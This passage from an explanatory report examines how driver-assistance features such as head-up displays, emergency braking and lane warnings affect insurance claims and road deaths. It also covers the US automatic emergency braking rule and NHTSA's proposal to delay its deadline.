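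Claims also fell for cars with a head-up display, though slightly less than for cars with blind spot detection and rear cross-traffic alert. This is encouraging, because drivers in Picco and colleagues' study sped a little more when a screen displayed their speed as a number. But Mazda's display projects speed and navigation directions onto the windscreen, so the result isn't evidence that marking pedestrians there would help.

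Traffic sign recognition, which displays speed limits and stop signs, had no clear effect. Relatively few cars had it, so the study could have missed a small benefit. A small or absent effect would also fit the earlier evidence that many speeding drivers know they are speeding.

Most of the features were associated with a higher average cost per claim, partly because sensors are expensive to replace. The average can also rise when a feature mainly prevents cheap crashes. Suppose insurers would have paid seven claims of $2,000 and three of $10,000, and a feature prevents four of the small ones. The average claim rises from $4,400 to $6,000, while the total falls from $44,000 to $36,000. Total payments for damage to other people's property fell for every Mazda feature and bundle except traffic sign recognition.

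### The effect on deaths

Deaths are too rare for most of these studies to examine separately. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, linked police reports to registration records for every vehicle in Texas from 2010 to 2018, including the great majority that never crashed.

The three economists used the fact that carmakers add new technology to different versions of a model in different years. The most expensive version of the Acura MDX, for example, got driver assistance in the 2015 model year and the mid-priced version in 2018, while the cheapest version didn't get it during the study. If crashes involving the most expensive version fall in 2015 relative to the others, the technology is a likely cause, because a steady difference between people who buy expensive and cheap versions wouldn't produce that pattern.

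| Type of crash | Change with driver assistance |
|---|---|
| Single vehicle, all severities | 14% fewer |
| More than one vehicle, all severities | 11% fewer |
| Single vehicle, fatal | 32% fewer |
| More than one vehicle, fatal | 1% fewer (interval: 22% fewer to 28% more) |

These estimates include any change in how people drive. If drivers with the technology took more risks, as some of the evidence on urgent warnings suggests, they didn't take enough to cancel its benefit. In data on more than 200,000 vehicle owners, Maheshri and colleagues also found only small differences in most characteristics between people who bought a version before it got driver assistance and people who bought it afterward.

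Emergency braking mostly prevents crashes with other vehicles, so it is surprising that the clear reduction is in fatal single-vehicle crashes. Maheshri and colleagues suggest that a lane warning might wake a drowsy driver, but they didn't test this, and it fits poorly with the PARTS finding that lane warnings alone had no significant effect. Their study treats driver assistance as a package, so it can't establish which feature saved lives. A carmaker might also have introduced better headlights or airbags at the same time.

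The effect on total deaths was small because few cars had the technology. Maheshri and colleagues estimate that its spread reduced road deaths in Texas by 1.89% over the period. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Nearly half of fatal crashes involved a single vehicle, and about 15% of vehicles had driver assistance by the end of the period, so a 32% reduction among those vehicles would prevent about 2.4% of fatal crashes. Road deaths still rose by 19.5%, mostly because people drove about 20% more miles.

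If every car had the technology and the same effect held, fatal crashes would fall by about 16%. This figure is only illustrative, because it extends an imprecise estimate from early systems in one state to every driver.

### The American braking rule

In the United States, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires new light vehicles to have forward collision warning, automatic emergency braking and pedestrian braking by 1 September 2029. The systems must work in daylight and darkness, and respond to a vehicle ahead at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and to a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (72 km/h).

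In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 1 September 2031. According to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. A safety campaign group quoted in the article called the change "an unnecessary delay". The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

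The delay would have little effect on whether new cars have emergency braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to install it in nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). But the rule is stricter than the promise, because it also requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h).

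Morrison's argument has some support. Maheshri and colleagues say that no system on sale meets the rule's strictest requirements, and Ford's comments after the two BlueCruise crashes are consistent with this. But cars stay on the road for many years, so those sold under a weaker standard between 2029 and 2031 could still be in use in the 2040s.
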